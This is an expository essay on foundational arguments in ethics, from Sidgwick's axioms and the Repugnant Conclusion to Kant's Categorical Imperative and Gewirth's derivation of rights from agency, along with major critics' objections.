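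The conflict would never arise in practice if a just God rewarded everyone who did their duty. Sidgwick looked for an intuition that duty would be rewarded and found only a wish that it should be. He and his wife Eleanor spent years investigating psychic phenomena, partly in the hope of evidence that people survive death, but found nothing as conclusive as they had hoped. The first edition of the *Methods* ended by saying that the search for a perfect ideal of rational conduct had been "foredoomed to inevitable failure". Later editions are gentler, but Sidgwick still held that without a guarantee that duty will be rewarded, reason supports both sides in any real conflict between duty and self-interest, so the stronger impulse decides.

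Moore thought the egoist's position was incoherent. He called the rationality of egoism an "absurd conclusion" and asked what it could mean for something to be an ultimate end "for himself". In Moore's view, if my happiness is good then it is simply good, and everyone has a reason to promote it. But the egoist can explain "for himself" without using the word "good". He means that he ought to pursue his happiness and that other people ought to pursue theirs, which may be false but isn't self-contradictory.

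### Are the axioms empty or disputed?

Nearly everyone accepts the axiom of justice, but it rules out very little. Sidgwick said it merely puts the burden of proof on someone who treats another person in a way he would himself complain of. A slave-owner could accept the axiom and cite race as the relevant difference, since it does not specify which differences count.

The other two axioms have more content, and people dispute them. Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that Sidgwick shifts between a weak and a strong version of each. In the weak version of benevolence, we ought to promote the greater good of others, other things being equal, but another duty may outweigh this one. In the strong version, we ought always to do whatever produces the most good. Utilitarianism requires the strong version, but the agreement Sidgwick cites is on the weak one. He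 names only two philosophers in support, Samuel Clarke and Kant, and Kant did not think that doing good makes it permissible to lie or kill.

Sidgwick also claimed that a "plain man" would say without hesitation that it is wrong to seek one's own happiness if this means sacrificing someone else's greater happiness. Hurka replies that Sidgwick had no evidence for this and that many people would find the principle too strict. The strong version also permits killing an innocent person whenever this would produce slightly greater benefits for others, and it is hard to imagine the plain man agreeing to that.

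Hurka's objection to prudence comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In Parfit's example, you wake up in hospital with temporary amnesia. Either you had a long and very painful operation yesterday, or you will have a shorter and less painful one today. Most people would hope that the long operation is already over, even though their life would then contain more pain in total. If that hope is reasonable, it matters when a pain occurs. This counts against the axiom as Sidgwick worded it, but less against his practical advice, because nobody ever has to choose between a past pain and a future one.

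A defender of Sidgwick could settle for the weak axioms and add that no others exist, so that nothing is left to outweigh benevolence. Hurka answers that utilitarianism would then depend on Sidgwick's long argument against ordinary moral rules, and that argument is not self-evident. The argument is also flawed because it treats a conflict between duties as a contradiction. On Ross's later view, a duty to keep an appointment and a duty to help the victims of an accident are consistent, since both are real and one outweighs the other.

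Hurka does take one of Sidgwick's complaints about ordinary rules seriously. If we simply see that harming people is wrong, we ought to be able to see exactly what counts as harming them, and we often can't. He adds that utilitarians have a similar problem, because it is not obvious whether they should aim at the greatest total or the greatest average happiness.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Sidgwick chose total happiness, writing that a population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. This implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everyone is very happy. Parfit called this implication the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

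Giving up Sidgwick's aim of maximizing total happiness is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because Parfit found that it also follows from principles that look much more modest. *In Defence of Repugnance*, by the American philosopher Michael Huemer (2008), reduces the argument to a comparison of three possible worlds. Positive numbers stand for lives worth living, and at 0 it makes no difference to a person whether they go on living.

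| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Huemer ranks these worlds by welfare alone, leaving aside justice, knowledge and anything else that might matter. He uses three principles:

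1. *Benign addition*: if we make everyone in a world better off and add people whose lives are worth living, the result is better.
2. *Non-anti-egalitarianism*: if two worlds contain the same people, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare, that one is better.
3. *Transitivity*: if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

Benign addition implies that A+ is better than A, because the original million each gain a point and the newcomers have lives worth living. Non-anti-egalitarianism implies that Z is better than A+. Z is therefore better than A, by transitivity.

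The argument does not depend on these numbers. If we start with *n* people at any level *h*, raise each by 1, and add *m* people at a tiny positive level *e*, the average becomes (*n*(*h* + 1) + *me*) / (*n* + *m*), which approaches *e* as *m* grows. A world in which everyone lives just above that average is better than the unequal one, and so better than the world we started with, however happy its people were.

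Anyone who accepts all three principles has to accept that Z is better than A, as Huemer does. Most philosophers want to reject this conclusion, usually by denying benign addition. They then have to explain how A+ could fail to be better than A when the original people would all prefer it and the newcomers would be glad to be alive. Excluding people who exist in only one of the two worlds from the comparison, as some philosophers propose, doesn't help, because A+ is still better for everyone who exists in both.

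Rejecting non-anti-egalitarianism means accepting that a more equal distribution of welfare can be worse even when total and average welfare are both higher. Hardly anyone thinks equality is bad in itself. Parfit explored a more promising reason, which is that the best things in life disappear in the move from A+ to Z, and many small gains might not make up for losing them.

A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, question transitivity. Huemer has two arguments against them. First, if I prefer one thing to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, a trader can charge me a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until my money runs out. The second argument uses four unrelated goods, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, each better than the next, with *s* better than *p*. Having *p* and *r* is better than having *q* and *s*, since *p* beats *q* and *r* beats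 *s*. But having *q* and *s* is also better than having *p* and *r*, since *q* beats *r* and *s* beats *p*, so each pair would be better than the other, which is absurd.

The argument from A to Z is valid, but someone more confident that A is better than Z than that all three principles are true can conclude instead that one of the principles is false. Sidgwick's test of consistency shows that there is a mistake somewhere, but not where. Huemer therefore has to argue that our intuition about Z is less trustworthy than our intuitions about the three principles. He suspects that we imagine living in each world and ask which we would prefer, which leaves out the 99 million people who would never exist in A. He also thinks we are bad at imagining large numbers.

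These are good reasons to be less confident that A is better, though someone who makes both corrections may still think it is. In *Against Equality and Priority*, Huemer (2012) later derives another disputed conclusion from similar premises, namely that equality has no value in itself and that a benefit to someone badly off adds no more to the value of the world than an equal benefit to someone well off. An egalitarian might take this as a further reason to doubt the premises.

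## Kant's derivation of the moral law from rational willing

Sidgwick's axioms specify what people should aim at, and he could not refute an egoist who aimed at something else. A century earlier, the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) had argued that no moral law could be based on an aim. His *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) begins with the claim that if "You ought not to lie" is a moral law, it holds for every rational being, human or not, whatever that being wants. Kant looked for the source of moral law in the idea of a rational will.

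### A law without an aim

Many commands of reason are hypothetical imperatives, which tell us what to do if we want something. Kant found these easy to explain. For example, the reliable way to bisect a line is to draw two intersecting arcs from its endpoints. If I know this and really intend to bisect the line, reason requires me to draw the arcs, because willing an end (as opposed to wishing for it) includes willing the indispensable means in my power. Kant calls this connection analytic, meaning that it is already contained in the concept of willing an end. But I can escape any hypothetical imperative by giving up the end. A moral law would have to be a categorical imperative, which applies whatever ends I have.

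Kant thought that we could work out what a categorical imperative commands from the bare idea of one. The argument concerns maxims, the principles on which people act, such as "when I am short of money, I will borrow some and promise to repay it, though I know I never will". Its steps are roughly these:

1. A moral law, if there is one, binds every rational being unconditionally.
2. A principle that depends on wanting some object, such as pleasure or wealth, binds only those who want it.
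3. What a being wants depends on its particular nature and circumstances, so no object of desire can be the basis of a law for every rational being.
4. If we take away all such objects, nothing remains of a law except its form, which is universality.
5. So all that a moral law can require of a maxim is that it conform to universal law as such.
6. So we ought to act only on maxims that we can at the same time will to become universal laws.

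Line 6 is the Formula of Universal Law, Kant's first statement of the Categorical Imperative. The "if" in line 1 is deliberate. At this stage Kant claims only that anyone who believes in duty is committed to the formula, and he leaves open whether duty is an illusion. The first "ought" therefore rests on the reader's belief in morality, and Kant has to justify that "ought" separately.

He defends lines 2 and 3 more fully in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), often called the second *Critique*. He argues that an object moves us to act through the pleasure we expect from it, and that only experience can show what pleases whom. A man may return an instructive book unread so as not to miss a hunt, or turn away a beggar he would normally help because he has just enough money for the theatre. Such a man is comparing amounts of pleasure and doesn't care about their source, just as a spender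 doesn't care whether his gold was dug from a mountain or washed out of sand. Even if all rational beings enjoyed the same things, Kant adds, their agreement would be a coincidence and could not amount to a law.

Sidgwick and Moore would reject this account of motivation. They thought reason could recognise that something is good, and that this gives everyone a reason to pursue it, whether or not they expect to enjoy doing so. Kant's argument rules out ends that people adopt because they want them. To rule out an end that reason recognises as good, he has to claim that it too could move us only through expected pleasure, and he does little to support this.

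Critics have worried even more about the step from line 5 to line 6. The American philosopher Bruce Aune pressed this point in a 1979 book. Conforming to universal law as such means obeying whatever laws apply to everyone, and Sidgwick's egoist can agree to that. The egoist believes in one such law, that all people ought to pursue their own greatest happiness, and he obeys it. Yet he can't will that everyone follow his maxim, because he does better when other people are generous. He therefore satisfies line 5, as he understands it, but not line 6.

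Kant would answer that the egoist's law has happiness as its object, so lines 2 to 4 have already excluded it. Line 6 then depends on elimination. Since no law with a particular aim is possible, the only requirement left is supposed to be that one can will one's maxim as a law. A sceptic can reply that no requirement is left. Henry Allison, a leading interpreter of Kant, tries to answer this objection with Kant's theory of freedom. He argues that an agent who can step back from all desires cannot treat a desire as a sufficient justification, and so needs a justification that would hold for any rational agent. If Allison is right, the formula does not follow from the concept of a categorical imperative alone, and Kant cannot derive it until the last part of the *Groundwork*.

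### The false promise

In Kant's best-known example, a man needs money and knows that he can never repay it. Nobody will lend him any unless he promises to pay it back by a certain date. Lying may be imprudent, since losing people's trust could cost him more than he gains, but sometimes it would pay. To find out whether it is right, he tests his maxim:

1. My maxim is to get money when I need it by making a promise I don't intend to keep.
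2. Suppose that, as a law of nature, everyone in need did the same.
3. Nobody would then believe such promises, and people would laugh at them.
4. So I could not get money by making one.
5. So I cannot consistently will both my maxim and the universal law.

Kant says that when we do wrong, we want the opposite of our maxim to remain the rule for everyone, but we make an exception for ourselves. A liar, for example, relies on people continuing to trust each other, and Kant is not predicting that one lie will destroy that trust.

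According to Kant, nobody can even conceive of the liar's maxim as a universal law without contradiction. We can conceive of other maxims as universal laws but cannot *will* them. A prosperous man decides never to help people in trouble, though he won't rob them either. A world in which everyone did this is conceivable, and Kant remarks that the human race might even get on better in it than in a world where people talk about sympathy but cheat whenever they can. But the man will sometimes need help himself, and by willing such a law he would deprive himself of it. Kant similarly thinks that the human race could survive if everybody neglected their talents, but that no rational being could will this, because talents are useful for all sorts of purposes. A maxim that leads to a contradiction in conception breaks a strict duty, which permits no exception in favour of our inclinations, while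 one that leads only to a contradiction in the will conflicts with a wider duty, which leaves some choice about how and how much to do.

Kant's argument for a duty to help others looks vulnerable, because a tough man might prefer a world in which he neither gives nor receives help. Kant acknowledges such people in a footnote, where he rejects the golden rule partly because many would gladly go without others' help if that excused them from helping. His own argument depends on the stronger claim that the tough man is irrational. Perhaps he is, if he has ends that he cannot give up and cannot be sure of reaching alone, since willing an end includes willing the means. But then the duty depends partly on the fact that human beings are needy. A rational being that never needed anything could will universal indifference without contradiction.

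### Hegel's objection and Korsgaard's answer

The second *Critique* contains a similar example. In it, I hold a deposit whose owner has died, and nobody else can prove that it exists. Kant argues that if everyone were allowed to deny such deposits, there would be no deposits, so the principle would destroy itself. In an essay on natural law published in 1802–3, the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel asked what would be contradictory about a world without deposits. He generalized the objection in his *Philosophy of Right* (1820), where he wrote that the absence of property is no more contradictory than the non-existence of some nation or family. Theft contradicts the view that there should be property, but the universal-law test gives us no reason to accept that view. The thief who agreed with Locke that there is no injustice without property could make the same objection.

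Hegel also thought that the test condemned good maxims. If everyone helped the poor, there would soon be no poor people left to help, so the maxim of helping them seems to destroy itself just as the maxim about deposits does. A more ordinary example is going to the beach on Mondays because it is empty then. If everybody did that, the beach would be full, yet the practice is harmless.

The test also seems to let bad maxims through if they are specific enough. Suppose the liar's maxim is to make a false promise on 3 May to a lender called Smith in order to buy a blue bicycle. Everyone could adopt that maxim without making promises worthless. Kantians answer that a person's maxim is the principle he really acts on, and this man would have lied just as readily on 4 May. That answers this example, but anyone who applies the test, including the programmers who have built a computer version of it,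 still has to decide how general the maxim is, and the result can depend on that decision.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gave an influential answer to Hegel in her 1985 article "Kant's Formula of Universal Law". She argues that the contradiction is practical, because universalising the maxim would defeat the agent's own purpose. Hegel may be right that a world without promises is consistent, but the liar plans to get money by promising, and his plan would fail in a world where everybody in need lied. The test does not presuppose that promising is a good institution, because the liar's plan already relies on it. Kant gives this reading some support when he writes that universal lying would make impossible "the promise and the end one might have in making it".

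Korsgaard's reading also covers some acts that need no institution. Suppose a man kills a rival to get his job. Killing would still be possible if everyone did this, so there is no logical contradiction in imagining it as a universal practice. But the killer wants to keep the job, and he could not keep it safely in a world where anyone who wanted it might kill him. Korsgaard concedes that murder from hatred is harder to deal with. If the killer only wants his victim dead, he can achieve that however many others do the same.

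Going to the beach on Mondays because it is quiet also remains wrong on this reading, since the purpose would fail if everyone did the same. A Kantian might say that the real maxim is to go when the beach is quiet and otherwise stay at home, which everyone could adopt. This is plausible, but it again makes the result depend on how we describe the maxim.

Korsgaard assumes that rational people will the means to their ends, which few would dispute. She also assumes that the liar must be able to will his maxim and its universal version together, but he can reject this. His lie works because most other people keep their promises, and he has no wish to change their behaviour. Willing a universal law of lying would defeat his purpose, but that doesn't show why he must be able to will one. He would first need a reason to accept the Formula of Universal Law.

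### People as ends in themselves

Allen Wood, in a note to his translation of Kant's *Groundwork*, notes that Kant later made little use of the universal-law formula. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797–8), which sets out a system of duties, Kant lists sixteen ethical duties but derives only one, the duty to help others, from the formula. He even denies there that anyone can prove, or needs to prove, that people ought to keep their promises. On Wood's view, the formula can rule out particular maxims, but the duty to help others is the only positive duty it can establish.

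The other fifteen duties rest on the Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" Kant means rational nature, the capacity to set and pursue ends. A lender who believes a false promise cannot share the borrower's purpose, because the borrower succeeds only if the lender doesn't know it. The borrower is therefore merely using him. We can see this without imagining a world where everyone makes false promises, which may be why many readers find this formula more convincing than the first.

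Kant derives it in three steps:

1. Each human being necessarily regards their own existence as an end in itself.
2. Every other rational being does so too, on the same rational ground.
3. So rational nature is an end in itself for everyone.

Deryck Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, divides this argument into two stages. The first establishes what each person must accept about themselves, and the second makes it binding on everybody else. Sidgwick's objection to Mill threatens the second stage, since people who each regard their own existence as an end need not regard anyone else's that way. Kant's defence rests on the phrase "on the same rational ground". If I think I matter *because* I am a rational being, I have to admit that other rational beings matter too. An egoist will deny that this was ever his reason for thinking he matters. Kant calls line 2 a postulate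 and says he will give the grounds for it in the last part of the book.

In another formula, Kant describes each rational will as making the universal laws it obeys. He calls this autonomy and uses it to connect morality with freedom.

### The argument from freedom

The third and last part of the *Groundwork* is meant to show that the moral law really binds us. The main argument is as follows:

1. A free will is one that can act without outside causes determining it, and for Kant these include its own inclinations.
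2. Every cause operates according to some law, so a free will must have a law, which it gives to itself.
3. A law that does not depend on any object of desire can only be the principle of acting on maxims that could be universal laws.
4. So a free will is subject to the moral law.
5. A rational being cannot act except under the idea that it is free.
6. The laws that would bind a free being also bind any being that cannot act without assuming its own freedom.
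7. So the moral law binds every rational being that has a will.

Kant supports line 5 by observing that no one can believe that something else is directing their reasoning and still regard the conclusion as their own judgement. Line 6 is the bridge premise, and because of it Kant doesn't have to prove that anyone actually is free.

Someone who accepts the observation about judgement can still reject line 5. To plan the quickest way to make a fortune, I have to assume that my reasoning responds to evidence, but not that I could act independently of all my desires, which is the freedom line 1 describes. Line 3 also has the same gap that Aune found in the earlier argument.

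Sidgwick complained in 1888 that Kant used "freedom" in two senses. If a free will is one that follows reason, wrongdoers are not free and we can't blame them. If it is one that can choose either way, it is unclear why its law should be the moral law. Kant's defenders answer that line 4 makes a free will *subject* to the moral law, and a will can break a law it is subject to. This answer allows us to blame wrongdoers, but it doesn't explain why the moral law should be the law of a will that can choose either way.

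Kant suspected that his argument was circular, because we seem to assume that we are free in order to think of ourselves as under moral laws, and then to conclude that we are under those laws because we are free. To escape the circle, he says that we regard ourselves from two standpoints. As parts of the world of sense, we have desires and are subject to the laws of nature. As beings who reason, we also count ourselves members of a "world of understanding", which our senses cannot reach. We would always act morally if we belonged only to the world of understanding, and always follow our desires if we belonged only to the world of sense. Because we belong to both, the law of reason appears to us as an "ought".

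This explains why a perfectly rational being would have no duties, since it would willingly do whatever duty requires. It is less clear why the rational standpoint should have authority over the other. Kant says that the rational standpoint belongs to our authentic self and that the world of understanding contains the ground of the world of sense. Someone who identifies at least as closely with what they love and want as with their rational will has little reason to agree. Kant ends by admitting that human reason cannot explain how pure reason moves anyone to act.

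### The fact of reason

Three years later, in the second *Critique*, Kant reversed the order and argued that we learn from the moral law that we are free. He imagines a man who claims that his lust is irresistible. If a gallows stood outside the house, ready to hang him as soon as he had satisfied his lust, he would soon discover that he could resist. Suppose instead that his prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest man. He may not know whether he would refuse, but he must admit that he *could*, because he knows that he ought to.

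Kant calls our consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason". He says we cannot infer it from anything prior, such as a consciousness of freedom. In his view, no deduction can prove the law, yet it is "firmly established of itself" and serves as the premise for a proof that we are free. This sounds as if he gave up trying to prove the moral law and adopted it as an axiom.

*Moral consciousness and the 'fact of reason'* (Kleingeld 2010) surveys interpretations of Kant's appeal to a "fact of reason". Many scholars think Kant merely asserts what he ought to have argued for. Paul Guyer calls the appeal "footstamping", and Wood calls it "moralistic bluster". Onora O'Neill and Paweł Łuków reply that Kant was describing how reason appears in ordinary life and was not trying to justify the moral law at this point. Kleingeld objects that Kant introduces the fact just before concluding that pure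 reason can move the will, as if the conclusion depended on it.

Kant's word *Factum*, which in eighteenth-century German could mean either a fact or a deed, allows other readings. Marcus Willaschek takes it to mean a deed, reason's own act of producing our consciousness of obligation. Ian Proops takes it as a legal term for the origin of a claim, which here would be the moral law's origin in pure reason. Kleingeld combines the senses of fact and deed, holding that the fact exists but that reason produces it, much as Rembrandt produced his paintings.

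On her reconstruction, Kant does have an argument, which starts from people deciding what to do. They can ask how to achieve an end, whether the end is worth pursuing, and whether to act on their inclinations at all. To ask this last question seriously, they must already recognise a standard that does not depend on inclination. Kant has argued that the only such standard is the law of pure practical reason, which "we call the moral law". On this reading, he does not rely on conventional moral opinions, which vary between societies.

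Kant's argument is better than mere insistence, but a sceptic can resist the step to a standard independent of desire. A person can question any one desire by asking how it fits with the others, for example whether ambition is ruining their friendships. It doesn't follow that they could question all their desires at once, or that they would have any standard left by which to answer.

In *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, Beyleveld denies that Kant retreated. He interprets the fact of reason using Gewirth's term "dialectically necessary", which describes a principle that every agent must accept, from its own standpoint, or else deny that it is an agent. Beyleveld thinks Kant claims this status for the moral law in both books. On his reading, anyone who acts faces the question of what they ought to do, and with it the idea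 of a categorical imperative. If they understand that idea, they must accept the command to comply with a categorical imperative, and so must accept that there is one. *The Sole Fact of Pure Reason* (2020), which Beyleveld wrote with Marcus Düwell, defends the same interpretation at book length.

The text offers some evidence for it. Kant says the second *Critique* presupposes the *Groundwork*, which had justified a formula of duty, and when he denies that the law can be deduced, he specifies that he means a deduction by theoretical reason. But he also denies that we can infer the law from our consciousness of freedom, which looks very much like what he had done in 1785. Beyleveld thinks the order of inference doesn't matter because freedom and the moral law imply each other. Kleingeld's view that Kant kept his aim and changed his strategy seems closer to what Kant wrote.

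Beyleveld's version is open to a familiar objection to the ontological argument, which tries to show from the concept of God that God exists. He notes that Kant compared his own argument with it. Critics of the ontological argument reply that we can learn from the concept only what God would be like if there were a God. Similarly, anyone who understands what a categorical imperative is must agree to obey one if there is one, but a sceptic can understand the idea and still doubt that there is one.

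Even if the sceptic concedes, the law still needs content. In *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason*, Beyleveld interprets the Formula of Universal Law as requiring each of us to act consistently with whatever every agent must accept. Kant proposes that every agent must accept that rational nature is an end in itself, while Gewirth starts from what every agent needs in order to act.

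## Gewirth's derivation of rights from the fact of acting

Alan Gewirth (1912–2004), a philosopher at the University of Chicago, tried to prove in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that anyone who does anything on purpose has to accept a moral principle. His argument starts from an agent whose purpose may be selfish or even criminal, and it does not appeal to sympathy, religion or moral intuition.

Deryck Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, calls this agent Albert and gives him a counterpart, Brenda. Suppose Albert is breaking into Brenda's house to steal her savings. If Gewirth's argument works, Albert must admit, just because he is acting on purpose, that Brenda has a right that he stop.

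### Albert's reasoning

Every line of the argument is something Albert says to himself:

1. I am doing this voluntarily, for a purpose of my own.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. Whatever my purpose, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it, so for me they are necessary goods.
4. So I must have them.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. So every other agent has a right to them too.

"Good" in line 2 means only that the purpose is worth achieving by whatever standard Albert uses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the examples of a burglar and of a man who eats as much as he can, though he knows it is bad for him. Both think their purposes are worth pursuing, since otherwise they would not act on them.

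Line 3 concerns what an agent needs whatever it wants to do. Climbing a mountain and growing tomatoes take different skills, but nobody can do either without some control over their own behaviour and some general abilities. Gewirth calls this control freedom, and an agent can lose it through violence, deception or addiction. He calls the general abilities well-being and divides them into three levels. Basic well-being includes life, health, food and shelter. "Nonsubtractive" well-being is whatever keeps an agent's abilities from shrinking, such as not being the victim of theft, lies or slander. "Additive" well-being is whatever increases those abilities, such as education, self-esteem and income.

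The "must" in line 4 expresses a demand. Albert wants to succeed, and he insists on having what success requires. He is not just observing that burglars need their health, as he might observe that plants need water.

Line 5 is the most disputed. The rights are claim rights, which consist in duties of other people towards Albert. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, defends the line by showing what happens if Albert denies it:

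1. Suppose I have no rights to freedom and well-being.
2. Then it is not the case that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone.
3. So other people may take them away.
4. So it is permissible for me not to have them.
5. But I must have them.

The last two lines contradict each other, and Albert cannot give up the last one, so he has to withdraw the supposition. At this stage his rights are only "prudential", because he claims them for the sake of his own purposes.

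The rights Albert claims become moral rights in line 6, when he has to uphold other people's interests as well. Suppose he says that he has the rights only because he is male, or unusually clever. This implies that he would not have them without that trait. But he would still be an agent without it, and the first five lines would still require him to claim the rights. He therefore has to say that being an agent is enough to have them, which means that Brenda, who is also an agent, has them too. Gewirth calls this the argument from the sufficiency of agency.

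### The Principle of Generic Consistency

Gewirth calls his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency: "Act in accord with the generic rights of your recipients" and with your own. Generic rights are the rights to freedom and well-being, and recipients are the people an agent's action affects. Albert's burglary breaks the principle because it damages Brenda's nonsubtractive well-being.

The principle also requires people to help others who cannot secure freedom and well-being by their own efforts, when they can do so without comparable loss to themselves. Gewirth had changed his mind on this point. In the Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Gewirth, Alan* (1992), Roger Pilon explains that in an earlier version of the argument the agent claimed only a right to act voluntarily and for a purpose, which led to rights against coercion and harm. In the later version, agents regard the goods they need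 for acting as their due, and other people may have to provide them. Gewirth eventually used the principle to defend a supportive state and even a right to economic democracy.

When rights conflict, the right to whatever is more necessary for action takes priority. Life is necessary for any action, whereas accurate information usually only makes success more likely, so Gewirth's principle would presumably allow a lie that saved a life.

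Gewirth thought that beings who are only partly agents have these rights in proportion to how close they come to being agents. Beyleveld thinks this was a mistake, because holders can waive Gewirth's rights, and only an agent can decide to waive a right. Beyleveld also argues from caution that Albert should treat anyone who behaves like an agent as one. Albert can observe that Brenda behaves like an agent, but he can't observe her mind directly. If he treats her as an agent and is wrong, he has violated nobody's rights, but if he treats her as a thing and is wrong, he has done exactly what the principle forbids.

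### What the argument reports

Gewirth argues that anyone in Albert's position must *claim* rights. He does not argue that Albert has rights because he is an agent, which would derive an "ought" directly from a fact and break Hume's Law. Strictly, then, his conclusion is that every agent must accept that all agents have rights, not that all agents have them. This is why Gewirth calls the principle dialectically necessary.

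An "ought" still has to enter Albert's reasoning. In Gewirth's wording, it enters with the demand "I must have freedom and well-being". Beyleveld's reconstruction, which programmers later used for a computer-checkable version, introduces it earlier and explicitly. Its bridge premise is that if doing something is necessary for achieving my purpose, I ought to do it or give up the purpose. This is close to Kant's principle that willing an end includes willing the means. Beyleveld thinks Albert must accept the premise because otherwise he has not understood what it is to try to achieve something. A burglar who knows the window is the only way in, fully intends to get in, and sees no reason to go near the window is confused about what he is doing.

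Albert needs freedom and well-being for any purpose, so he can't avoid this "ought" by changing his purpose. He has to accept that he ought to defend them, unless he is willing to damage his ability to act. This doesn't imply that he values being an agent for its own sake, since his only purpose might be to end his life.

Most critics accept the argument up to this point, and it is an achievement to derive a fairly definite list of needs from the bare idea of acting. But so far the argument has established only an "ought" addressed to Albert about his own interests.

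### From needing something to having a right to it

In a 1981 book, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre chose Gewirth's argument as the best recent attempt to base morality on reason alone. He agreed that every rational agent must want some freedom and well-being, but objected that claiming a right to something is different from needing or wanting it. If I have a right to something, then other things being equal you ought not to stop me having it, which doesn't follow from my needing it, however badly. And if I claim a right because of some characteristic, I must grant the same right to anyone else who has that characteristic, whereas saying that I need something doesn't commit me to granting anybody anything. MacIntyre therefore accused Gewirth of introducing the concept of a right into the argument without justification.

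MacIntyre also argued that rights presuppose social rules, which have existed in some societies and not in others. Claiming a right where there are no such rules, he said, would be like presenting a cheque in a society without money. Gewirth answered this kind of objection by pointing out that slaves have claimed a right to freedom against masters who recognised no such right, as black South Africans did under apartheid. These examples show that a person can intelligibly claim a right that their audience rejects. They do little to support line 5, though, because the slaves were making the moral claim that slavery was unjust, not merely saying that it got in the way of their plans.

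Gewirth's critic Martin Golding said he could not grasp what a merely prudential right was. A customer who tells a waiter that he wants coffee is expressing a wish, and Golding asked whether the customer has a "moral gun" in the waiter's back. Gewirth replied that philosophers have long talked about prudential "oughts", which are based on a person's own interests, and that some rights are legal rather than moral, so he saw no reason why there should not be prudential rights too. He also distinguished between prescribing *to* people and prescribing *for* them. Albert addresses his demand to Brenda, but he needn't suppose that she accepts his authority to make it.

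Golding's sharpest point was about the proof by contradiction. A person can decline to say that others ought to leave him alone without saying that they may interfere. An amoralist, who has no use for words like "ought" and "right", does just that. He never reaches the line about what other people may do, so he never contradicts himself. Gewirth had raised this objection against himself in *Reason and Morality*, and he agreed that it would be conclusive if a prudent person could really manage without such words. He argued that nobody can:

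1. Something threatens my life, and I can save myself only by doing X.
2. So I ought to do X.
3. So I ought to be free to do X.
4. So other people ought at least not to stop me doing X.

Even an amoralist who wants to live has to accept line 2, because it is only about what his own purpose requires. Line 4 is about what *other people* ought to do, and Gewirth thinks it follows from the meaning of "free".

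Suppose Albert and Brenda are in the sea after a shipwreck, with only one lifebelt. Albert thinks he ought to grab it. He wants Brenda to hold back, but he need not think that she ought to. He may think she ought to grab it herself, for the same reason that he ought to. If Albert can think this without contradicting himself, line 4 does not follow.

Beyleveld answers that the "ought" in line 4 is relative to Albert's purposes. Brenda ought to hold back by the standard of what Albert needs, but it does not follow that she ought to hold back for the sake of her own purposes. This makes the inference much easier to accept, but it weakens the conclusion. Similarly, hens ought to stay where they are by the standard of what a fox needs. If Albert's right amounts to an "ought" of this kind, he can claim it, and Brenda can agree that he has it while seeing no reason to respect it.

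Bernard Williams, the most influential of Gewirth's critics, made a similar objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). I could want people to leave me alone, and do my best to stop them interfering, without holding that they are permitted to interfere or that they are not. If I had to make a rule allowing or forbidding people to take away my freedom, I would certainly forbid it, but I might make no rule at all.

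*Williams' False Dilemma* (Beyleveld, 2013) considers four positions Albert could take on interference against his will. Albert could regard it as required, as something others have a right to do, as impermissible, or as neither permitted nor forbidden. The first two would imply that he ought to want the interference, and the last allows him not to mind it. But Albert has already accepted that he ought to oppose it, so only the view that it is impermissible fits his commitments.

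I think, on Williams's behalf, that this rules out the first two positions but not the last. A view that leaves a question open does not conflict with one that settles it. The rules of chess neither require nor forbid drinking during a game, so a player whose doctor has forbidden alcohol can accept both the rules and the doctor's orders. Albert's own needs can likewise give him a reason to resist even if he has no opinion about what Brenda may do.

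Beyleveld has a further argument, which he says "surely constitutes a refutation of all scepticism" about this step:

1. Suppose Albert decided to treat Brenda's need for freedom and well-being exactly as he must treat his own.
2. He would then have to accept that Brenda has rights to them.
3. He would be taking the same attitude to her need as he must take to his.
4. So the attitude he must take to his own need already amounts to claiming rights.

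Line 4 does not seem to follow. Albert must think of his own need, "I, Albert, ought to protect this". If he thinks the same about Brenda's need, he has a duty to protect somebody else, and it is natural to say that she has a right to his protection. When the need is his own, the same thought gives him a task but nobody else a duty. The thought therefore implies a right only when the person who has the need is different from the person who ought to protect it.

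### From Albert's right to Brenda's

Even if we grant Albert his prudential right, an egoist can say that others should not interfere with him and still see no reason to leave them alone. Gewirth considers this inconsistent, because Albert claims the right on the ground that he is an agent, and Brenda is an agent too.

Williams accepted that inference, writing that if being an agent is enough to give Albert the right, it is enough in Brenda's case. He thought the mistake came earlier, when Albert first claimed the right. Albert, as an agent, can reasonably say "Let others not interfere with my freedom", and Brenda can reasonably say the same about hers. Albert can admit that she is as rational as he is, but her reasons for doing something are not in themselves reasons for anyone else to do anything. Sidgwick had made much the same complaint about Mill's argument for the general happiness.

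Gewirth's argument therefore has a problem on either meaning of "right". If the word means only that Albert's purposes require Brenda to leave him alone, then universalising the claim commits Albert only to accepting that Brenda's purposes require him to leave her alone. He can accept that and still carry on with the burglary. If it means that Brenda has a real duty to him, then he must grant that he has one to her, but his needs alone have not shown that she has such a duty.

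Williams added that if wanting freedom entitled Albert to it, then wanting Brenda's savings would entitle him to those too, since he wants his particular projects to succeed as much as he wants anything. Beyleveld has a good reply to this. Albert can give up any particular purpose, and with it the need for whatever that purpose requires, but he will still need freedom and well-being for whatever he does instead.

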